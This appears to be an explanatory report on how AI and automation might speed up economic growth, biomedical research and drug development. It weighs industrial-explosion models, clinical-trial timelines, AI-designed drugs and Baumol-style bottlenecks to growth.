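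Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The data come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. He was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's tables cover 398 industries in 2017, and he combined them with data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out. The equation is

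x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up along the way, such as the coal in a blast furnace, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Consumers get nothing. The solution in which every industry's output is positive gives von Neumann's maximum growth rate, and the doubling time is 0.693/g.

Spending on robots and computers replaces wages. Binder assumes a robot that costs $30,000 to make and works almost nonstop. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The cost of the computing that replaces workers' brains is much less certain. Binder uses a central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, but the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

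The table shows how the result changes as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. Factories run around the clock but still stop for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| + cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| + costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| + delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
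| + consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

If factories kept their present hours, the last two doubling times would be about 18 months and 3 years.

These rates are so much higher than today's mainly because of reinvestment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder explains that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building more factories makes little sense when nobody is available to work in them, but an automated economy could build the workers too.

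Binder's figures also show that making robots and computers ten times as expensive would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18. He says this would not slow growth significantly. The economy would still grow extremely fast, but the cost of replacing people matters more than his essay suggests.

### Getting there from today's economy

The fastest-growing mix of industries is very different from the present one. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of US output to about 17%, construction from about 5% to almost 20%, and metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Robots would account for only 1.4%.

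Binder therefore simulated the change from one mix to the other, with living standards held at their present level. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because so little of today's economy produces them. Electricity takes longest, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The next doubling would take about a year and a half, and later ones would level off at roughly 1.3 years each, as in the two-plant example.

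Converting existing buildings would save a few months at most. Much of the surplus is housing, which is unsuitable for making machines, and people need most of the rest. In the early years, prices of physical goods would probably rise as investors competed for machine tools and builders, and factories might even hire more people.

Investing much less in the automated sector slows growth surprisingly little. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into the sector each year, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%. The difference is this small because an automated sector that reinvests everything soon outgrows the outside investment that started it.

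### Could the doublings keep getting shorter?

So far we have assumed that technology doesn't improve. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if robots and factories become twice as easy to make, their number will grow twice as fast. They use learning curves like Wright's law to estimate how often the ease of making them might double.

| Field | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
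| Robots | 1 |
| Computer hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

They conclude from this that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The figure for robots comes from an investment firm that did not publish its data. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy are Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β, which count doublings of research effort, not production, so they apply here only if research effort grows as fast as the number of robots.

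If cost halves every three doublings and the first three take a year each, those take 3 years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take 9 months. The series 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... adds up to 6 years, so the model has a finite-time singularity. The singularity would come after 2 years if cost halved with every doubling, and after 10 years if it halved every five doublings.

Any steady learning curve has this effect, because copying alone gives a growth exponent of 1 and learning adds to it. Wright's law rarely produces acceleration in an ordinary market, because sales would have to rise steeply each time the price fell. In a fully automated economy, the robots' output can be used directly to make more robots. This helps explain why Davidson and William MacAskill, in the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, think the case for a self-improving loop is stronger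 in physical industry than in software.

The extrapolation eventually becomes absurd. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that sunlight could power about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. By then, the number of robots would double every few hours in their middle estimate, and in less than a second in their most aggressive one. They limit the doubling time to days or weeks, based on a comparison with animals. The method also relies on learning curves, which describe cost, and a factory that costs half as much does not necessarily take half as long to build.

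Building time can be added to the growth equation. Suppose each unit of equipment makes a units of new equipment a year, and each new unit starts working after a delay of τ years. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a = 1 and a delay of six months, the economy doubles about once a year. If the equipment becomes ten times as productive and the delay stays the same, the doubling time falls to about three months, so growth is less than four times as fast. A delay that never shrinks also rules out a singularity, for the same reason that a fixed generation time does.

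The delays could shrink. Most factories take one or two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews could build most structures in three to six months. The average piece of material would sit unused for only about half that time, because builders install some of it just before the factory opens. If buildings tied up their materials for two years on average, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, and the economy would double every 17 months. Chip plants already take years to build, and the tables could miss a narrow bottleneck, such as the supply of chip-printing machines, because they group it into a much larger industry.

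Some improvements would need no new inventions. Automated companies could do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. They could also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so for almost all of that time the machine adds very little to the economy's total output.

Old production methods might be useful again too. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which would be preferable if robots were cheap. With free labour, the US economy could copy itself less than half as fast today as in 1947, because engineers have spent the decades since replacing workers with machines. Binder's central estimate is that changes like these would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months if nothing were set aside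 for consumption. The estimate depends on several guesses, especially about how flimsy equipment can be.

### The energy to build more energy

A power system can reproduce only as fast as it generates the energy to build more of itself. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate enough energy for another panel. If all the energy went into making more panels, their number could therefore grow by at most 10% a day and would take about a week to double.

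Current solar power is far slower to pay back. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a payback time of about 1.6 years for an all-electric US economy that runs on solar panels, longer than for any other industry it compares. Most of a panel's material is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years.

Binder and the AI model Claude designed a solar power system meant to last one year. Its panel is a thin plastic film, similar to the sheets farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Including the energy and time needed to build the factories that make the parts, the doubling time is at least 16 days. Across several designs, the minimum doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with long transport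 delays.

This limit applies only to energy, and it relies on technology that nobody has used on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts, for example, has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips may take longer to reproduce than power systems, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics. Energy therefore doesn't rule out doubling in weeks, but these other parts of production might.

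### Raw materials, heat and the room left on Earth

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that producing 30 times as much as we do now would take more of the resources we currently use than the world has. This is clearly right for oil. Binder estimates that building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

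Metals are a smaller problem. As miners turned to poorer deposits over the first several doublings, producing each tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc might take two to three times as much equipment. In Binder's model this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, since mining is a small part of the economy. Manufacturers can also switch materials, for example from copper to aluminium, whose ore is plentiful. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current, but weighs half as much. For the one-year solar system, known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present power use. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably avoid caesium.

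Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth more. At prices projected for 2030, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar, so doubling takes about 17 or 18 months instead of 11. The solar figure is optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, and nights are longer.

Heat sets a limit that better mining cannot remove, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and the economy uses about 18. If nuclear plants supplied 1,200 terawatts, or 1% of the sunlight, the extra heat would directly warm the planet by about 0.6°C, and climate feedbacks could double or triple that. Six doublings would take energy use from 18 terawatts to about 1,200, and four more would add at least 9°C. Solar panels on the ground could supply more energy with less warming, because they mostly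 use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. But covering all land with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is little more than eight doublings from today. Forethought's more generous estimate is a 3,000-fold increase, or fewer than twelve doublings.

An economy that doubled every year would therefore run out of room to grow on Earth in about a decade, unless it learned to produce much more from each unit of energy. This limit also weakens the projection that doubling times could fall to hours. Davidson and Hadshar count about 30 doublings because they start from the tiny number of humanoid robots, though they acknowledge that other equipment could limit the growth in robots. The economy's factories, power plants and mines can double only eight to twelve more times. If costs halve with every three doublings, that many would shorten a one-year doubling time to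 between three weeks and two months. Further doublings would probably require moving industry into space.

### Buyers, laws and jobs that robots cannot do

Even with enough energy, people have to want all this production. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a good answer for the first few doublings, but a tenfold increase takes only a little over three.

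After that, most of the demand would have to come from investors and governments competing with one another. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government worried about its neighbour's weapons would find that gap hard to ignore, but this is a prediction about politics that input-output tables cannot support.

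The same is true of Binder's reply about regulation. He expects laws to slow the build-out but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years, so some government would always allow them. That argument is most convincing if any country can build the machines. But the few countries that control the supply chain for advanced chips could hold back everyone else for some time.

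Some tasks may also be impossible to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could leave the other 19 to machines, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This assumes that workers freed from other tasks can learn the remaining one. If it requires rare skills or a licence, the shortage would come much sooner. Even 20-fold growth is little more than four doublings, after which the size of the workforce would limit the economy again.

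The broadest criticism comes from Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on an online forum. Grilo thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. He is right, and Binder concedes most of the point. Binder thinks economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which he says "may be right". The tables show what would follow if machines could do all the work, but whether they will be able to depends on AI and robotics.

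### Robots in 2026

Binder expects robots to follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. The machines are therefore good enough for much skilled work when someone competent controls them, and an AI that could do every remote job could control them too.

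That last step is true almost by definition, since controlling a robot is a remote job. It gives no reason to expect that AI which is excellent at programming or mathematics will soon be good at manual work. Reed's point about practice applies here too, since there are far fewer recordings of people repairing pumps than there are computer programs.

Binder reports that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have connected them to homemade robots. This supports his view that general AI skills at least partly carry over to robots.

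Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can also fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes after developers train them on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. These tasks are much simpler than building and running a factory. Binder concedes that current humanoid robots may lack dexterity and intelligence, but he expects advanced AI to solve both problems easily.

Price no longer looks like the main obstacle. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Both are below the $30,000 in his calculation, but he assumes a robot that can replace a skilled worker, which these cannot yet do.

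Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever built by May 2025. In Binder's simulation, the number passes 20 million about four years after full automation, more than 200 times as many. Construction would be the largest industry in the fast-growing economy he simulates, but learning to assemble cardboard boxes does little to prepare a robot for a building site, where the surroundings change every day.

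One way to measure progress would be to count the human hours that go into making a robot, including those in mines, steelworks, chip plants and on building sites. A factory like FANUC's removes only the hours spent on final assembly. If the total hours per robot halved, the same number of people could make twice as many robots. If they fell close to zero, production would be limited by how fast robots could build more robots rather than by the number of people.

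## Biology and medicine

Most experiments in biology can go only as fast as the living things they study. Tests on cells usually take days or weeks, tests on animals take months, and trials in people often take years. AI can plan experiments and analyse the results much faster than people can, but it cannot make a cell divide or a lung heal on demand. Many people still hope for more from AI in medicine than in any other field.

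### Fifty to a hundred years of progress in a decade

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to do research in biology, predicted that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" is developed. He defines this as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people.

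The argument depends on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include CRISPR, which lets researchers edit chosen genes, and mRNA vaccines. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests they depend more on skill than on luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

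The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because the delay is obvious only in hindsight. Bacteria contain many other odd sequences, and a researcher in the 1990s would have had to study a lot of them without knowing which one mattered.

Amodei lists five things that would limit even very intelligent AI. Processes in the outside world run at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few measurements to choose between many clever theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Human constraints, such as laws, habits and the duty not to harm people, rule out some shortcuts. The laws of physics rule out others. He considers the first three the most important for biology, along with human constraints once clinical trials begin.

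He expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because of these limits. Some experiments have to follow others, and each takes a minimum amount of time. He is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into one year, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10. The two views are consistent if the minimum durations mainly delay the first results, and many parallel projects then finish at about the same time.

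This speed-up is bounded, and Amodei explicitly rejects an instant singularity. In the growth equation from the first section, a tenfold speed-up raises the constant k and leaves the growth exponent p unchanged. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks other limits would soon matter more to the rest of science than further gains in intelligence.

Some of Amodei's predictions go beyond compressing a century of progress. He considers it possible to reduce death rates from cancer by 95% or more. Those rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% in a hundred years and take almost 150 years to cut them by 95%.

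### Better tools, fewer drugs per dollar

The history of drug development is a reason for caution. In 2012 the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues compared the number of new drugs approved in the United States with the industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, they found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

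Halving every nine years for 60 years is a fall of about a hundredfold, the figure Scannell gives in a later essay for the OECD. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* puts the average cost of a new drug by 2010 at $2.17 billion, including failures. It jokingly extends the trend to 2329, when one drug would cost more than the whole world produces.

Over the same decades, researchers' tools improved greatly, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than that of computing. Yao (2021), in *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, identifies three main explanations for why this did not make drugs cheaper. A new drug has to be better than the existing ones, which keep working and become cheap when their patents expire. Regulators demand more evidence than they used to. Companies also began to search for molecules that act on a single protein, although nobody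 understood most diseases well enough to know which protein mattered.

The last explanation is the most relevant to AI. If blocking a protein does nothing for patients, a company that becomes a thousand times better at finding molecules that block it will only produce failed drugs faster.

Scannell and other researchers reported in 2020 that drug research productivity had stopped declining around 2010 and had since recovered a little. But regulators still approve only about 12% of drug candidates, a share that has barely changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Eroom's law also gives every drug equal weight, whether it cures a disease or extends a cancer patient's life by a few months.

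### How much time could AI save?

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that affects the target, then test its safety in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 trials test safety in a small number of people, Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, and large Phase 3 trials provide the evidence that regulators require.

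Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that going from a target to a candidate molecule usually takes three to four years. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* puts the usual time before the first human test at four to five years. The other figures in this example are round assumptions, including the success rates, which multiply to 12%.

| Stage | Time | Chance of success |
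|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule | 3.5 years | |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | |
| Phase 1 | 1 year | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 2 years | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 3 years | 62% |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | 90% |

A drug that passes every stage takes 11.5 years. Patients with a given disease will probably wait longer, because the first candidate usually fails. Suppose a company tests one candidate at a time and always has the next one ready. Most candidates fail early, so the average one spends only about three years in trials and review:

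1 + (0.6 × 2) + (0.216 × 3) + (0.134 × 1) ≈ 3.0

The decimals are the chances of reaching each later stage. Each candidate has a 12% chance of approval, so one approval takes about 3.0 / 0.12 = 25 years of trials and review. Adding the 4.5 years before the first trial makes the average wait 29 years.

| What changes | Time for a drug that succeeds | Average wait for an approved drug |
|---|---|---|
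| Nothing | 11.5 years | 29 years |
| Finding a molecule takes no time | 8 years | 26 years |
| Each stage fails half as often | 11.5 years | 16 years |
| Trials take half as long | 8.5 years | 17 years |
| All three | 5 years | 7 years |

Instant discovery saves 3.5 years either way. Halving the failure rate raises the chance of approval from 12% to 42% and nearly halves the wait, although it doesn't help a drug that would have succeeded anyway. Companies can also shorten the wait by testing several candidates at once, if they can pay for the extra trials.

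All three improvements together make developing a successful drug only 2.3 times as fast. Amodei assumes that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, so his forecast depends on much shorter trials as well as faster discovery.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says that AI chose the drug's target and designed the molecule. According to Singh, these two steps took 18 months, about half the usual time.

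The trials will take much longer than discovery did. BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row* reports that rentosertib entered Phase 2 in August 2023. Insilico announced results in November 2024, and the first Phase 3 patients received the drug 22 months later, in September 2026. That wait alone was longer than the whole discovery stage. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) says the Phase 3 trial will treat 320 people for 52 weeks and should run until the end of 2029.

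The Phase 2 result was promising, but the trial split only 71 patients among four groups, so a few people could change an average considerably. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than before. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico’s AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reports a decline of 62.3 millilitres for patients on a placebo. According to DonanımHaber, the later journal article put that decline at 20.3 millilitres, which makes the drug's advantage about a quarter smaller.

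The table shows how far four drugs had come by early December 2026.

| Drug | Disease | Stage | People tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Awaiting a US decision | Nearly 3,000 | About 70% had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Phase 3 | 71 in Phase 2 | Better lung capacity on the highest dose |
| ISM6331 | Mesothelioma, a cancer | Phase 1 | 36, including other cancers | Tumours shrank in 4 of 22 mesothelioma patients |
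| ISM9528 | Pain | Early Phase 1 | 1 | The body absorbed the drug quickly |

Zasocitinib has by far the strongest evidence. Takeda, its owner, expects a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the first quarter of 2027. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two trials, 61% and 52% of psoriasis patients improved by at least 90%, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo. Zasocitinib later cleared the skin completely in more than 2.5 times as many patients as Sotyktu, an approved drug, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Because both drugs act on the same protein, zasocitinib is good evidence that AI can help design a better molecule for a known target, but it doesn't show that AI can find the right target.

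The cancer result shows how misleading early percentages can be. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that 40% of mesothelioma patients responded to the highest dose of ISM6331, but that was two patients out of five. The true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85% (95% confidence interval).

Success rates across many drugs would be more informative. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above average, but only about 40% passed Phase 2, which was normal. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives newer Phase 2 figures of 45% for AI companies and 29% for the industry. The two sources disagree about the normal Phase 2 rate, so the size of AI's advantage depends on which baseline is used. If the newer figures are right and nothing else changes, the same number of candidates would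 produce about 55% more approved drugs. Insilico's own chief scientist, Ren Feng, says that AI has not yet shown a higher clinical success rate because too few drugs have completed the late stages.

### Automated laboratories

AI is already saving a lot of time in the laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein. The models ran specialised design programs for a day or two without scientific guidance. The same job can take a specialist weeks or months.

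Two outside companies then made and tested the 1,320 designs. They confirmed binders for 14 of the 15 targets. Depending on the model and setup, 23% to 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. All 90 designs against one bacterial protein with a smooth surface failed. A binder is only the first step towards a drug.

One of the testing companies, Adaptyv, runs an automated laboratory that accepts designs from people or AI agents over the internet. Its machines repeat experiments many times faster than people with pipettes, but testing new proteins still takes weeks. If one round takes two days of design and three weeks of testing, a team can complete about 16 rounds a year. Instant design would raise that only to 17, so further gains have to come from faster tests or from better designs that need fewer rounds.

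Some delays are only waiting time, which AI can remove without making any chemical reaction faster. In the same article, Anthropic had Claude interpret a chemist's raw measurements of a compound, which took less than 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement, although the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing for that kind of measurement. Most of the four days was apparently spent waiting.

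Adaptyv's approach works well because every protein goes through much the same test, but new research often requires an awkward procedure that nobody has done before. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

### The enzyme search

Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in 2026, partly to make discoveries like CRISPR more systematic. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first major result on 23 September. The company had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

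*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They selected about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. Biologists already knew the enzyme, but the repeats and a neighbouring gene suggested that it belonged to a larger system. Laboratory tests showed that the virus's host turns the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA, as happens in CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

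Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it. The team had studied these enzymes for four years without publishing the result, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

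Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberate copying. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six authors are senior experts.

The dispute matters more for how independently AI can do research than for how fast biology can advance. Searching 200,000 enzymes in 21 hours is impressive even if the search was well guided, since Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months. The bigger delay comes after the search. Decades passed between the first sighting of CRISPR repeats and a useful tool. If biologists working with AI explained the new system and found a use for it within a year or two, that would support Amodei's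 forecast much more than the search does.

### Experiments that speed up later experiments

Biology has a feedback loop, because most of the discoveries on Amodei's list are ways to measure or change living things, and each makes later experiments easier. But Eroom's law shows that this loop can be weak. Cheap DNA sequencing gave researchers far more data but didn't make it much easier to tell which drugs would help patients.

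The loop would be stronger if new tools shortened the slowest experiments. Ageing is the clearest case. A trial that waits to see whether people live longer could take 20 years, whereas one that measured a reliable sign of ageing in the blood might take a year, so researchers could run 20 in succession in the same time. Amodei thinks such a measure might be the most important thing missing from ageing research. The measure would have to track ageing itself, since a drug could otherwise improve the measurement without making anyone live longer.

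Simulations could shorten the loop further. The Danish company BioinvestGPT uses DNA data to create virtual patients and predicts how they will respond to a drug. According to KSL, the company gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials in advance, and five of the first six were right. Some simulations of this kind take a month or less.

Six forecasts are far too few to establish that the simulation is reliably right five times out of six. Someone who tossed a coin for each trial would get at least five right 11% of the time. If the simulation were that accurate, it would be very valuable. Of 100 candidates entering trials, about 12 would normally succeed. The simulation would keep 10 of those 12 and wrongly keep about 15 of the 88 failures, so 40% of the remaining candidates would succeed. That success rate is about what halving the failure rate at every stage would achieve, but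 patients would lose two useful drugs.

Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, said at a conference in Shanghai that good models exist for atoms, electrons and proteins, but not yet for people. Patients differ in their genes, surroundings and forms of disease. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could learn to predict the shapes of proteins because researchers had spent decades collecting precise data on them. No comparable data exist on how whole bodies respond to drugs.

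Amodei agrees that the data are poor. The protein measurements he once collected often did not show which cells the proteins came from. He answers that AI could design better experiments and instruments as well as analyse existing data. That is a good answer in the long run, but those experiments would take time, and a model of patients would need testing against real trials. Companies will therefore probably use simulations to choose which trials to run long before simulations replace many of those trials.

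### Rules and recruitment

Governments and companies could shorten trials without any advance in biology. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial is due to last about 39 months, but each patient takes the drug for only 12 months. Much of the remaining time goes to recruiting patients and waiting for the last of them to finish. If each of the trial's 47 hospitals and clinics enrolled one patient every three months, enrolling all 320 would take about 20 months, and twice as many sites could do it in about 10.

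Better drugs would also need fewer patients. For a common type of trial, the number of people required in each of two groups is roughly

n = 16 / d²

where d is the average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.1, each group needs 1,600 people, but if d is 0.5, 64 are enough. This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which worked very well, won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been possible.

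Safety is harder to establish quickly. A side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients could still affect up to about one person in 1,000. A drug for millions of people therefore needs a large trial or careful monitoring after approval, even if its benefits are obvious.

Regulators can change some of the rules. In the autumn of 2026, US health officials announced measures to speed up trials, which could also help companies use predictive AI in them. In Abu Dhabi, Insilico Medicine tested the pain drug ISM9528 in a person about four months after choosing it (*Establishing Local R&D Loop in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The only volunteer was the company's chief executive, so the test provided very little evidence about safety. Pain is also unusually quick to study, because researchers can measure a drug's effect within hours.

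AI companies impose limits too. In August, Anthropic did not let the general public use Claude Fable 5 for protein design, because the same capabilities could help someone make biological weapons. It has since let biomedical organisations apply for access to its Mythos models, which have fewer restrictions.

Other delays come from the treatments themselves. Generate Biomedicines (2026) used AI to engineer GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma given only twice a year. In the antibody's two Phase 3 trials, asthma attacks are counted over 52 weeks, just long enough to study two doses.

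## The economy as a whole

An ordinary desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet average income in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had for the previous century. Jones (2026) treats this as a puzzle for anyone who expects AI to bring explosive growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers improved this much without raising the growth rate, so a few fields might also accelerate enormously while gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, grows at its usual pace.

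One possible explanation is that the economy needed electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers just to keep growing at 2%, in which case AI could be the next invention that maintains that rate. Jones takes this possibility seriously, but his main explanation is that progress in one part of the economy does little for the whole when the other parts stay slow.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they used to, so their wages have risen. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or musicians would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects nursing, teaching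 and hairdressing.

It also slows total growth. Suppose 100 workers make goods or provide services, and people always want equal amounts of both. At first, each worker produces one unit of either. Productivity then rises by 10% a year in goods and stays the same in services.

| Year | Output per goods worker | Goods workers | Service workers | Output of each | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
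| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 24 | 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 0.9% |
| 48 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 0.1% |

Goods workers become a hundred times as productive, but total output only about doubles. By then almost everyone works in services, so further progress in making goods adds little to total output.

### Why unlimited software would add about 2%

Real consumers are more flexible than this. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily people replace one thing with another when prices change. In the example, σ is 0 because people insist on equal amounts. If σ is 1, they spend a constant share of their money on each thing, whatever its price. If σ is between 0 and 1, they buy more of whatever gets cheaper, but its share of their spending falls.

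Computers fit the last description. The share of US business income that goes to computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are now everywhere. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy around such weak links. Its numbers changed from draft to draft before the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published it on 23 November 2026. The March draft set σ at 0.3, the average estimate in a review of studies of how easily machines replace workers.

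For two groups of tasks, the weak-link production function is

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each kind of work, and a₁ and a₂ are their weights. At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

Y = 1 / (a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂)

If Y₁ becomes infinite, its term in the sum disappears, but the other term remains and keeps Y finite. In general, if tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

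(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

This is the source of Jones's claim that infinite software would make the country just 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of his examples, in which cognitive labour is assumed to be half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19% when AI replaces all of it. The formula gives the 19% if σ is 0.2.

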